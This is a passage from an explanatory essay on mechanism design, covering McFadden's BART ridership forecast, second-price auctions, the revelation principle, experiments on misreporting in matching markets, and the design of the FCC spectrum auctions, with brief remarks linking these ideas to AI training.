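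### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the 1970s, McFadden, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, made a conditional forecast of this harder kind. He forecast how many people would commute on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway then under construction around San Francisco. Access Magazine published his account in 2002.

Planners at the time relied mostly on "gravity models", which divided a city into zones and estimated the number of trips between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models were little help in predicting demand for a form of transport that did not yet exist. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual travellers and modelled how they chose between their options.

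In a model of this type, called a multinomial logit, each option has a score *V* that depends on features such as its cost and journey time. The forecaster estimates how much weight people give to each feature from the choices they already make. The share of people who choose option *i* is

e^*V*ᵢ ÷ (the sum of e^*V* over all the options).

Suppose that driving scores 1 and the bus scores 0. Then e ÷ (e + 1), or 73%, of travellers will drive, and 27% will take the bus. If a planned railway's fares and journey times give it a score of 0 too, the forecaster can predict, before anyone has ridden the train, that 58% will drive, 21% will take the bus and 21% will take the train.

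The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team predicted 6.3%, and in 1975 the actual figure was 6.2%. Their forecasts for other ways of getting to work were less exact:

| Way of getting to work | Actual share | Predicted share | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | 0.1 too high |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | 1.2 too high |
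| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | 2.7 too high |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | 4.1 too low |

The forecast for BART must have been so accurate partly by luck. McFadden says the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. The form of the model may also have contributed to the errors. In the example above, the train takes the same proportion of travellers from cars as from buses, whereas a real railway probably appeals more to people who already use the bus. That would make a forecast too high for buses and too low for cars, as this one was. Even so, the team's forecast of 6.3% was much closer than the official 15%. The comparison is a little unfair to gravity models, since McFadden says the official forecast was only loosely based on one and included some "BART boosterism".

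The forecast worked as well as it did partly because a new railway changes people's options without necessarily changing how they weigh time against money. McCarthy (1982), in *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models*, tested this with data on Bay Area commuters from before and after BART opened, and found that the weights estimated from the earlier data still held afterwards. This is good evidence for one region and one kind of trip, but McCarthy described the existing evidence as inconclusive on whether such models carry over to new settings.

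### What a designer needs to stay fixed

Designers face the Lucas critique every time they change the rules. Suppose Bob has always cut the cake and also chosen first. He cuts one huge piece and one tiny one, and takes the huge one. He cuts unevenly because he wants more cake and the rule lets him choose first. If Alice chooses first instead, the same desire gives him a reason to cut evenly. A parent who predicts from Bob's past cuts will miss this and expect another uneven one. A design that relies on Bob wanting more cake can therefore survive a rule change that defeats a design based on how he used to cut.

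McFadden accepts that people often misjudge their options, but thinks they learn habits that stop them from straying far from their own interests. Forecasts that assume self-interest are therefore often roughly right, even though people are not perfectly rational. A designer may need greater accuracy, especially if a few participants who misunderstand the rules can spoil the result for everyone.

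Premise 3, that economists could design institutions well without being able to forecast well, is therefore plausible if "forecast" means predicting what the economy will do next year. Designers still have to predict how people's motives will lead them to behave under rules that nobody has tried, and those motives have to stay the same when the rules change. That is a reasonable assumption about Bob's desire for cake, but it is less safe for an AI model in training, because developers use training rewards to change what the model is inclined to do.

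## Incentive compatibility: rules that work without knowing what participants want

People's responses to new rules are easier to predict if the rules give each participant one action that is best whatever the others do. The designer then has to predict only that people will do what is best for them, and doesn't need to know what they want. The standard example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Shengwu Li notes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that people were selling stamps to collectors this way as early as 1893.

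### The second-price auction

Each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. If they all bid their values, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

To see why bidding one's value is best, let *v* be any bidder's value and *m* the highest of the other bids. The bidder does not know *m* and cannot change it.

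- If *m* is below *v*, a bid of *v* wins at a price of *m*, for a gain of *v* − *m*. Any other bid above *m* wins at the same price, and a bid below *m* gives up the gain.
- If *m* is above *v*, a bid of *v* loses and costs nothing. The bidder could win only by bidding above *m*, and would then pay more than the painting is worth to them.
- If *m* equals *v*, the bidder gains nothing whether they win or lose.

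So no other bid ever does better than *v*. When all three bidders are truthful, the cases work out as follows:

| Bidder's value | Highest rival bid | Result of bidding truthfully | Result of other bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | Wins, pays 7, gains 3 | Above 7: the same. Below 7: gains nothing |
| 7 | 10 | Loses, gains nothing | Above 10: wins but is 3 worse off. Below 10: the same |
| 4 | 10 | Loses, gains nothing | Above 10: wins but is 6 worse off. Below 10: the same |

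The proof holds even if rivals bid foolishly. If the second bidder bids 12, the first still does best by bidding 10 and losing. Economists call rules strategy-proof when truth-telling is best whatever the other participants do.

Before the bids arrive, the auctioneer doesn't know who will win or what the price will be, but does know that the painting will go to whoever values it most. In the notation used for the cake, *S* contains every outcome in which the person who values the painting most gets it, and *T* contains every possible combination of values.

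The bidders don't have to forecast either, as they would in a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid. There, someone who values the painting at 10 gains nothing by bidding 10, so they have to bid less, and how much less depends on what they expect their rivals to bid. If they expect no bid above 5, they might bid 6 and lose to a rival who values the painting at 7 and bids 6.5. Because of the bad forecast, the painting goes to someone who values it less.

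The guarantee does not cover the seller's revenue. If the bidders' values were 10, 1 and 1, the painting would sell for only 1. New Zealand's government had this problem when it sold spectrum by second-price auction. A seller can set a minimum price without giving anyone a reason to lie, but choosing the minimum that raises the most money requires a forecast. Suppose there is only one bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A minimum price of *r* brings in *r* × (1 − *r*/10) on average, which is highest when *r* is 5. If the value could be anything up to 20, the best minimum is 10. A minimum price can also leave the painting unsold, which breaks the guarantee that it goes to the person who values it most.

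### Searching all possible rules

Sellers could use many other rules, including open bidding, several rounds or haggling, and nobody could examine them all. The revelation principle, which economists developed in the 1970s, makes it unnecessary to do so. For any equilibrium that participants reach under any set of rules, a designer can get the same outcomes by asking them to report their types, in such a way that telling the truth is an equilibrium.

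The proof works by having the designer act on the participants' behalf. Suppose three people bid for a painting in a first-price auction, and each person's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, each bids two-thirds of their value. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and enter a bid of two-thirds of each reported value. Someone who values the painting at 10 would report 10, and the auctioneer would bid 6.67. If this person could gain by reporting 9, for a bid of 6, they could also have gained by bidding 6 instead of 6.67 in the original auction, so the original bids would not have been an equilibrium.

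The designer can therefore search only among rules that ask for types and reward honest answers. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the condition such rules must meet to be strategy-proof. Let *F*(*t*, *r*) be the outcome when one participant reports type *t* and the others report *r*, and let *u*(*x*, *t*) be how much a participant of type *t* likes outcome *x*. Then

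*u*(*F*(*t*, *r*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*F*(*s*, *r*), *t*)

for every participant, every true type *t*, every false report *s* and every *r*. A weaker version requires truth-telling to be best only on average, given what participants believe about one another. If no rules of this kind achieve a goal, no rules at all achieve it, however ingenious they are.

Under the principle, truth-telling may be only one of several equilibria, and participants may settle on a worse one. The principle also doesn't address whether participants can see that honesty is best.

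### What no rules can do

The revelation principle helps theorists prove that some goals are impossible. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately studied voting rules that involve no chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and choose among three or more options, any of which could win. They proved that such a rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can ever gain by voting dishonestly, only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

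In an election where nine people each vote for one candidate, four prefer A, three prefer B, and two prefer C but would rather have B than A. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. The two supporters of C can get a result they prefer by voting for B, who then wins by five votes to four. Every other non-dictatorial voting rule also rewards dishonest voting in some situations, though the situations differ from rule to rule.

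Designers can avoid this result by narrowing the range *T*. Suppose three colleagues want the office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. If they agree to use the middle request, the temperature will be 20. The person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the middle request is still 20. The person who wants 18 can change the result only by asking for more than 20, which makes the office warmer. The second-price auction also avoids the result by narrowing *T*, in its case to bidders who care only about getting the item and paying as little as possible.

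The other famous limit concerns trade. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, so that it is uncertain which of them values it more. They proved that no rules can ensure a trade whenever the buyer values the item more, if both are free to walk away and no outsider contributes money.

Suppose an item is worth 4 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. The rules could have the buyer pay whatever value the seller reports and the seller receive whatever value the buyer reports. Both would then report honestly, because neither's report affects their own price. But the buyer would pay 4 and the seller would receive 6, so someone else would have to supply the other 2. A fixed price of 5 needs no subsidy, but it prevents a sale when the item is worth 6 to the seller and 9 to the buyer. If the price is instead halfway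 between the two reports, the seller who values the item at 4 might ask for 5.5 and the buyer who values it at 6 might offer 4.5, so they miss a deal that would help both. The losses from missed deals usually shrink as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

### Rules that do not depend on guesses

Bidding two-thirds of one's value in a first-price auction is best only if there are exactly three bidders, their values are spread evenly over the same range, and they all know this and expect the others to act on it. A designer who relies on the two-thirds rule is predicting in detail what bidders believe.

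In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson objected to this kind of assumption. As Li explains, Wilson thought game theory was good at "explicitly analyzing the consequences of trading rules", which participants really know, but weaker where it assumed they also knew how likely everyone else was to have each type. The "Wilson doctrine" is the resulting advice to design rules that do not depend on such details.

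Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, two of the three economists behind the 2026 work on alignment and control, turned this advice into a theory in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005). They asked what a designer can achieve whatever participants believe about one another. For a broad class of problems, the rules must make honesty best for each participant, whatever private information the others have, as long as the others are honest too. If each participant's value does not depend on what the others know, this condition is equivalent to strategy-proofness. The second-price auction meets it, but an auction in which the auctioneer bids two-thirds of each participant's reported value on their behalf does not.

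Gabriel Carroll studied a different kind of ignorance in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015). An employer often doesn't know everything a worker could do. Suppose the employer knows of one option, careful work, which produces output worth 100 and requires effort that the worker counts as a loss of 9. The employer might offer a bonus of 10 for producing 100, expecting careful work to leave the worker with 1 and the employer with 90. But the worker may also know a shortcut that takes no effort and produces the same output 15% of the time and nothing otherwise. The shortcut gives the worker 1.5 on average, so the worker takes it, and the employer's average profit falls to 0.15 × 90 = 13.5.

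Suppose the employer instead pays 30% of output. Careful work now gives the worker 30 − 9 = 21, and the shortcut only 4.5. The worker may have other options unknown to the employer, but will choose one only if it pays at least 21 on average. Average output must then be at least 21 ÷ 0.3 = 70, of which the employer keeps at least 49. Carroll proved that when employers judge contracts by the worst case in this way and cannot fine workers, no contract beats the best fixed share, which is 30% in this example.

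The employer doesn't need a list of the worker's options, but still has to know how productive and how demanding careful work is. The employer also has to predict that the worker will choose whatever is best for the worker.

### What the guarantee still assumes

Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics with Wilson, was puzzled early in his career that the most celebrated theorems in economics rest on unrealistic assumptions. In his Nobel lecture, *Auction Research Evolving* (Milgrom, 2021), he argues that such assumptions help show how economic forces work, but that designers have to adapt the resulting rules to the conditions in which people will use them. Four assumptions are especially important for strategy-proof rules.

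- Participants have stable aims. A bidder who wants the painting more because a rival wants it has no fixed value to bid, and an AI agent's aims may change in training.
- Participants understand the rules well enough to see that honesty is best, or trust someone who says so.
- Participants do not collude. If the person who values the painting at 7 agrees to stay out in return for a payment of 1, the price falls to 4. The winner then gains 5 instead of 3, at the seller's expense.
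- The designer keeps to the rules. An auctioneer who opens a bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.9. Bidders who suspect this will bid less than their values.

The second-price proof also assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them. Oil companies bidding for the same field do not, because each can only estimate how much oil is there. The amount is roughly the same for all of them, so the company that wins has probably overestimated it. Milgrom explains that each company should allow for this "winner's curse" when it bids. The rules must also cover everything participants can do to one another. In a footnote to *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) points out that the theory leaves out what happens after the mechanism ends, such as one participant throwing a brick through another's window.

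### How often people misreport

Researchers have tested whether participants understand the rules mainly by studying systems that match people to jobs and places. The National Resident Matching Program assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, based on how applicants rank the jobs and how hospitals rank the applicants. It uses a version of deferred acceptance, a procedure whose basic form is strategy-proof for applicants. The programme modifies the procedure to accommodate couples, but simulations suggest that only about one applicant in 10,000 could gain by misreporting. The programme prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order of preference.

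*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) asked 561 medical students after the 2012 match whether they had ranked according to their true preferences. About 17% said they had not, but this probably overstates how many were confused. Only 5% said they had ranked strategically. Another 11% gave other reasons, often their partner, family or location, and some of them may have taken "preferences" to mean only their professional ones.

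A later experiment avoided the ambiguity by using money. For *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 students shortly after they had submitted their real rankings. The students ranked five imaginary hospital programmes and received a gift card worth between $5 and $50, depending on where, if anywhere, the same procedure placed them. Anyone who wanted more money should have ranked the programmes by value, but 23% did not. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of this gap arose because students assigned low test scores by the experimenters were both less likely to get a good place and more likely to misreport.

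Real university applicants make similar mistakes. In Hungary, they can apply for the same course with and without a tuition waiver. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver. Between 12% and 19% of these mistakes, or roughly one or two for every hundred applicants, affected the result, at an average cost of $6,600. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, 2021) found that applicants to psychology programmes in Israel often ranked a place without funding above the same place with it, although the funding had no conditions.

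In *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026), groups of 18 parents competed for 18 places at seven imaginary schools, and anyone who got their first choice received £55. Only 26% ranked the schools truthfully under deferred acceptance. This figure may be unusually low, since truth-telling in earlier experiments ranged from 16% to over 90%. A basic failure to understand the instructions does not seem to explain it, because 88% of participants passed a comprehension test.

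These results don't contradict the proof, since no misreport in Freer and colleagues' deferred-acceptance groups helped the participant who made it. But they weaken guarantees about the outcome as a whole. Che, Grenet and He (2025) point out in *Allocating Students to Schools* that a school system cannot observe what pupils want, so it can reliably respect their preferences only if they have a reason to reveal them. If pupils misreport, a procedure that is fair according to the rankings they submit may be unfair according to their true preferences.

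Some people who misreport may understand the rules. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) considers whether students leave out schools they are unlikely to get into to avoid disappointment. If so, the designer has misjudged the types in *T*, and honesty is not best for these students. In an earlier draft of the Hungarian study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó report that the rate of mistakes quadrupled after a reform made waivers harder to get on some courses. This fits the disappointment explanation, but applicants may also take less care over a waiver they do not expect to get. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tried to make possible disappointment more vivid by asking half of their students where they expected to be placed and reminding them of the answer before they ranked the programmes. It made no difference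 to how many were truthful. Neither result settles the matter, and both explanations may be partly right.

### Making the best choice obvious

Li's answer to misunderstanding is to choose rules that make the best action easier to recognise. He starts from the puzzle that people bid differently in two auctions that are equivalent in theory. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at which the second-last bidder quit. Deciding when to quit is therefore like choosing a sealed bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. But when John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin compared the two in 1987, the price matched the theory in 76% of ascending auctions and in no more than 20% of sealed-bid ones, and the gap remained after thirty rounds of practice.

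Suppose you value a painting at 10 and the price in an ascending auction has reached 6. If you quit, you get nothing. If you stay and plan to quit at 10, at worst you get nothing. You can see that you should stay without thinking about your rivals. Once the price passes 10, staying can only lose you money, so you should quit.

A sealed bid of 11 is no better than a sealed bid of 10, but you have to work through the cases to see this. The higher bid can look better because with 10 you might lose and get nothing, while with 11 you might win at a price of 4 and gain 6. But whenever 11 wins at a price of 4, so does 10.

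Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative, judged at the point where the two first differ. Rules are obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone. The ascending auction meets this standard, but the sealed-bid second-price auction does not.

Li tested the idea in the laboratory with several pairs of mechanisms. In the last five of ten rounds, prices differed from the prediction by an average of $4.99 in sealed-bid auctions and $1.77 in ascending auctions. The difference is large, given that a winner who played correctly could expect to gain only about $4. In another pair, four people shared out four cash prizes in order of priority. When they submitted rankings in advance, 36% of games ended differently from the prediction, compared with 7% when they took turns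 picking from the remaining prizes. Unusual tastes are unlikely to explain the errors when the prizes are money, although fear of disappointment could also play a part.

Rules that are obviously strategy-proof also require participants to trust the designer less. If an auctioneer invents a rival in an ascending auction, you may pay more than you should, but you still do best by staying in until the price reaches your value. Li proves more generally that a designer who can make only promises that each participant could check for themselves can achieve exactly the outcomes that obviously strategy-proof rules achieve. Participants have good reason to want this protection, since Google once wrongly implied that its advertising auctions were strategy-proof, and the residency match made the same mistake about its old procedure. Both errors were apparently accidental.

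However, the definition captures only one kind of simplicity. A chess player in a winning position has an obviously dominant strategy, because the worst result of playing it is a win, but may be unable to find it. Many goals also can't be achieved by any obviously strategy-proof rule. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that one such goal is stable matching, in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

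The organisers of a stable match therefore have to rely partly on explanation, which has had mixed results. In Rees-Jones and Skowronek's experiment, students who had taken advice from the matching programme's website were 12 percentage points more likely to be truthful, though they may already have been more careful. The organisers of the Israeli psychology match gave applicants a lecture showing that honesty was best, but some were still not convinced.

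Organisers can also choose rules under which mistakes do little harm. Freer and colleagues compared deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, with two procedures that are not. Parents misreported about equally often under all three, but under deferred acceptance misreporting rarely changed where anyone went. The drawback was that parents got schools lower on their lists. On average they got their 2.84th choice under deferred acceptance, compared with their 2.35th under a procedure that ignores schools' priorities and is designed only to place people high on their lists. But under that procedure, half of the participants missed out on a school they preferred while someone with lower priority got in.

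## Spectrum auctions

Phone companies and broadcasters need a licence to use most radio frequencies, or spectrum. The American government has auctioned these licences since 1994, and the early auctions are the best-known evidence for premise 2, that economists design some institutions well. Those auctions raised far more than anyone in government or industry had expected, so the designers succeeded without a good revenue forecast. But they still had to predict how bidders would respond to the rules, and they learned much of that by experiment.

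### From hearings to auctions

Until the 1980s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses spectrum for non-government use, held hearings to decide which applicant would best serve the public. The hearings were slow, but Milgrom notes that some people favoured them because regulators could press applicants to serve various interests. Applications for mobile phone licences overwhelmed the system in the early 1980s, with hundreds submitted for some small areas. Congress then allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery.

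Anyone could enter the FCC's licence lotteries. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Beauty Contests to Auctions* (2024), a published conversation with Milgrom and the FCC economist Evan Kwerel, Kwerel recalls about 400,000 applications for the least valuable mobile licences. Some winners quickly sold their licences to real phone companies. Others kept theirs for years, leaving customers in those areas without service.

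In 1993 Congress told the FCC to start auctioning spectrum licences. The main goal was efficient and intensive use of the spectrum, and raising money was secondary. Congress also wanted to prevent a few companies from getting most of the licences, and to help small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minorities.

The FCC had never run an auction. Kwerel's team published proposals that cited academic papers, and phone companies began calling the economists named in the footnotes to ask what the proposals would mean for them. Pacific Bell hired Milgrom and Robert Wilson, AirTouch hired Preston McAfee, and the FCC hired John McMillan.

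### Why not sell licences one at a time?

Auction houses usually sell one item after another. This works badly for complementary licences, which are worth more together than apart. A phone company may value a licence for Minneapolis more if it already has one for Chicago, because holding neighbouring areas makes it easier to build a customer base and manage interference.

Suppose a national company values licences in two cities at $10 million together, but at only $2 million each separately. A local firm in each city values that city's licence at $4 million. The national company should get both, because $10 million is more than the local firms' combined $8 million.

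If the FCC sells Chicago first, the national company has to guess what Minneapolis will cost. If it expects to pay $7 million, it will bid no more than $3 million for Chicago, and the local firm will outbid it. Without Chicago, Minneapolis is worth only $2 million to the national company, so the other local firm wins it. The licences end up with firms that value them at $8 million in total, although the national company values the pair at $10 million.

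Guessing too low also does harm. Suppose the national company expects Minneapolis to cost $4 million, but the local firm there values it at $9 million. The national company buys Chicago for $4 million and then bids up to $8 million for Minneapolis, the value a second licence would add. It loses and is left with a Chicago licence that cost twice what it is worth to the company. The local Chicago firm would have made better use of it.

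### The simultaneous multiple-round auction

Milgrom took his inspiration from the silent auctions that charities hold. Guests write bids for a ski weekend or a bottle of wine on sheets of paper around a room, and can move on to something else if their favourite gets too expensive. But he had noticed that clever guests waited until the last few seconds to bid, so that nobody had time to respond. He and Wilson kept the simultaneous sale and added rules to prevent this. The FCC's auction worked as follows:

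1. Companies paid a deposit before they could bid. The FCC returned it to those that won nothing, but could deduct penalties from it.
2. In each round, companies bid on as many individual licences as they liked, within limits on how much spectrum they could hold. The FCC published the bids after the round and allowed time for companies to revise their plans. This reduced the guesswork that causes trouble when licences are sold in sequence.
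3. A new bid had to beat the previous highest by a minimum increment of between 5% and 20%. This kept the auction moving. A price takes 48 rounds to rise tenfold in steps of 5%, but only 13 in steps of 20%. The FCC used larger increments when there was more bidding, and smaller ones when bidding was slow.
4. An activity rule stopped companies from waiting to see what others did. In Milgrom's basic version, a company cannot bid for more spectrum in one round than it did in the round before. The FCC allowed five waivers, so that a company could occasionally pause without losing its right to bid.
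5. A company could withdraw a winning bid, but had to pay a penalty. The penalty was any shortfall between the withdrawn bid and the eventual sale price. This gave some relief to a company that had won only part of the set it wanted, while discouraging frivolous bids.
6. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids on any of them. A company that lost Chicago could therefore still switch to Minneapolis. McAfee had proposed closing each licence separately after several quiet rounds, but a company might then have to give up on its first choice early or risk finding the alternatives closed.

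Some people told the FCC that the auction design was too complicated to work. Milgrom wanted to demonstrate the design with spreadsheets, but his client refused to pay, so he hired a research assistant with his own money and gave Kwerel the result on a floppy disk.

In the first version of the two-city example, where both local firms value their licences at $4 million, the new rules solve the problem. The national company can see that both prices are still affordable, so it keeps bidding until the local firms drop out. It gets both licences for about $8 million.

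The second version is harder. When the Chicago firm drops out at $4 million, the national company holds the highest bid there, but the price of Minneapolis keeps rising. Once Minneapolis passes $6 million, the pair costs more than it is worth to the company. If the company stops bidding, it must pay $4 million for a Chicago licence that it values at $2 million. Economists call this the exposure problem. The company could withdraw its Chicago bid, but the activity rule can make withdrawal less useful, because the Chicago firm may have lost its eligibility to buy the licence when it stopped bidding.

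Milgrom published a partial guarantee in 2000, six years after the first auction. If the licences are substitutes for every bidder and everyone bids straightforwardly at the current prices, the licences will go approximately to the companies that value them most. Licences are substitutes if a rise in the price of one never makes a bidder want fewer of the others. The range *T* therefore excludes complementary licences, such as the two in the example.

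In practice, bidders can sometimes manage exposure. Milgrom helped advise the cable company Comcast in a 2006 auction. Comcast wanted about two-ninths of all the spectrum for sale, spread across every major American city, or nothing. His team tracked the total that all bidders would owe if their current bids won. This total rises early in an auction and then levels off as companies reach their budgets. If it levelled off at $9 billion, for example, two-ninths of the spectrum would cost about $2 billion. The team's forecast was accurate, and Comcast got the licences it wanted. Bidders still had to forecast prices, but they could do so from their rivals' actual bids.

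### Where theory gave no single answer

The FCC also had to choose between open and sealed bids. Milgrom and Robert Weber had proved in 1982 that, for a single item, an open ascending auction raises at least as much on average as sealed bids if the bidders' estimates of its value tend to be high or low together. Seeing rivals bid reassures a company that it has not greatly overestimated the value, so it worries less about the winner's curse. But open bidding also helps companies to collude, because each can check whether the others are keeping to a bargain. Theorists could not tell which effect would be larger. The FCC chose open bids, a decision that McMillan called a matter of judgement, according to Alexandrova and Northcott.

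Package bids raised a similar difficulty. If a company can make a single offer for Chicago and Minneapolis together, it no longer risks ending up with only one of them. But smaller bidders may struggle to compete. Suppose the national company values the pair at only $7 million and bids that amount. The local firms value their licences at $4 million each, so they should win, but each has bid only $3 million. They need to add more than $1 million between them, but each would prefer the other to pay it, and if both wait, the national company wins.

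Whether package bids would help depended on how much more the licences were worth together, which only the companies knew. The FCC decided against allowing them, but Congress later ordered a review of whether to do so. Banks, Olson and colleagues then attributed the defects of the existing design largely to an assumption that licences are worth the same to every bidder, or that bidders' values tend to be high or low together.

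No economist had a model of the whole auction. Most models described perfectly rational bidders with unlimited budgets competing for one item, but the FCC was selling hundreds of licences to companies that had never bid for spectrum.

### Plott's test beds

The experimental economist Charles Plott and his colleagues at Caltech tried to fill these gaps with test beds, small controlled trials of a complete set of rules. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott 1997) describes how they first tried out broad rules, then helped develop the software, and finally used what they had learned to help manage the first auctions.

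Some of the experimental results were unexpected. In one kind of auction, the price rose continuously and bidders dropped out until only one was left. Some bidders stayed in after the price passed their own value, just to make a rival pay more, even though they risked winning something they didn't want at that price. The resulting price bubbles were bigger when bidders could see that rivals were still in. Standard theory says bidders can only lose money by staying in past their own value, but using this to predict when they will drop out assumes they don't care what their rivals pay. Hiding who was still in helped, but if everyone sat in the same room, the click of a key or the blink of a screen could reveal it.

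Alexandrova and Northcott also emphasise the finding that the effect of one rule depended on the other rules and on details of the software. Theory alone usually could not predict how, so the experimenters had to test complete sets of rules and retest them after every significant change.

The experimenters tested the FCC's auction software in three stages. First, Caltech students used it to bid in mock auctions, with valuations the experimenters had assigned them. The experimenters then paid the same students to try to break the system, for example by withdrawing from the bidding and starting again, and to keep diaries of what happened. Finally, a separate program repeated all the calculations to check that the software had done them correctly.

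Plott also sat on a committee that advised the FCC during the first auction, in July 1994. His team knew from laboratory experiments that the time between rounds made little difference to efficiency, so the committee could safely speed the auction up or slow it down.

The test beds did not settle every question, and some of the evidence for the FCC's judgement calls came from later experiments, after it had chosen open bids and ruled out package bids. But the experimenters could see how people behaved under the rules before billions of dollars depended on it. Those trials gave them the conditional forecast they needed, of what would happen under this particular set of rules.

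### Did the licences go to the right companies?

From 1994 to 1996 the FCC held seven auctions and sold several thousand licences for about $20 billion. Other countries copied the design, and, by Milgrom's count in 2021, governments had used some version of it to sell more than $300 billion of spectrum.

Myers (2023), in *Spectrum Auctions*, draws on 25 years at the British communications regulator and puts efficiency ahead of revenue as a goal. He calls an auction efficient if it allocates the licences to the bidders that value them most. Companies keep those values secret, so nobody can check directly whether the auctions were efficient, and high revenue does not show that they were.

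Alexandrova and Northcott mention several encouraging signs. Similar licences sold for similar prices, many companies managed to buy groups of licences that fitted together geographically, and there was little resale in the following years. None of these is conclusive. Prices can be similar because companies have tacitly agreed to keep them all low. Resale may also be rare because a licence's owner and a firm that values it more cannot agree on a price.

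Experimenters also checked the auction's efficiency in the laboratory. They ran mock auctions with students that resembled the real one as closely as possible in the number of licences, the rules and their best guesses at the companies' valuations. Because they knew what each licence was worth to each student, they could see that the laboratory prices were efficient. Prices in the real auction followed a very similar path, which suggests that they were efficient too. The test is ingenious, but it relies partly on guesses about the companies' valuations, which nobody could observe.

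Even an auction that is efficient in this sense may not serve the public best. A company might value a licence highly because owning it would keep out a competitor. The FCC guarded against this by capping how much spectrum one company could hold in any area.

### How bidders exploited the rules

Suppose two companies are bidding for two identical licences, each worth $10 million to either company. If both try to win both licences, they will drive the price of each up to $10 million and make no profit. But if each settles for one licence at $1 million, each gains $9 million. They may be able to reach this arrangement without talking, by each bidding for only one licence while prices are low.

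Open bidding made it easier for companies to signal to each other. Some used the last three digits of a bid, which were worth almost nothing in such a large auction, to identify themselves or to name a market where they would retaliate if a rival did not back off. In 1997 the FCC announced a $650,000 fine against one of them, Mercury PCS. The FCC later had bidders pick their bids from a list, so they could no longer choose the final digits. The designers had known that open bidding could help companies collude, but not exactly how.

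Some winning bidders could not pay. The FCC let small businesses buy certain licences in instalments, and new companies such as NextWave bid very large sums. *Winners' Curse*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, estimated that about $4 billion of the roughly $10 billion bid for one class of mobile licences was at risk. NextWave went bankrupt in 1998, and a long legal dispute over its licences followed. The FCC's announced totals therefore overstated what it could be sure of collecting. The payment terms also weakened the claim that the auctions were efficient, because a company that may never have to pay can bid more than a licence is worth to it.

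### New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland

Auctions in other countries went wrong in more obvious ways. In the early 1990s New Zealand used second-price auctions, in which bidders do best by bidding honestly, but set no minimum price. A university student who bid $5 for a licence to run a small-town television station paid nothing because nobody else bid.

In 1993 Australia auctioned satellite television licences to the highest sealed bidder. It required no deposit and set no penalty for failing to pay. An unknown company outbid the big broadcasters, including Rupert Murdoch's, and then defaulted. A string of resales delayed the start of pay television by nearly a year. The designers had not allowed for a bidder who could default at no cost.

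Switzerland sold four mobile licences in 2000 in an ascending auction, a format similar to the successful American one. Nine companies were interested at first, but weaker ones withdrew because they expected to lose to established operators, and the government let companies bid jointly. Just before the auction, only four bidders remained for the four licences, so each could expect to pay the very low minimum price. The government tried to postpone the sale but had not reserved the right to do so, and it received about a fifteenth of what it had hoped for.

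These governments needed to consider what would happen if only one person bid, if the winner could not pay, or if too few companies turned up, much as engineers need to know how bridges fail. They could do this without predicting who would win or how much the licences would sell for. The American designers had seen the first two mistakes before they wrote their own rules.

### Whose goals did the auctions serve?

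Edward Nik-Khah, who studies the history of economics, thinks economists have taken too much credit for the American auctions. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) quote his argument that the evidence does not support the "widespread impression" that game theory dictated the design. In his account, telephone companies steered much of their consultants' work, and the FCC and the economists largely replaced the government's goals with their own.

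The philosopher Francesco Guala replied that theory and experiments did help show that the simultaneous auction was better than its main rival, which allowed package bids. But he also considered his account and Nik-Khah's largely complementary. Santos and Rodrigues take a similar middle position, accepting that economists took an active part in creating the market, but not that their work made bidders behave as auction theory describes.

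Nik-Khah is right that the companies had a stake in the rules. Most of the academics worked for future bidders, and a regional company such as Pacific Bell may have had good reason to oppose package bids, which would have helped national competitors. But a company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal bad, and anyone can test proposed rules in a laboratory, regardless of who suggested them. Milgrom's client also would not pay for the spreadsheet that helped persuade the FCC.

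The criticism is stronger when applied to the auctions' goals. Experiments can show whether rules lead to efficient results, but not whether efficiency should matter more than spreading licences among many companies. Congress wanted both, and the auctions did worse at spreading licences. In terms of the cake example, Nik-Khah's complaint is mainly about who chose the acceptable set *S*. Economists can deserve credit for reaching a goal even if they, or their clients, had too much say in setting it.

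### The incentive auction of 2016–17

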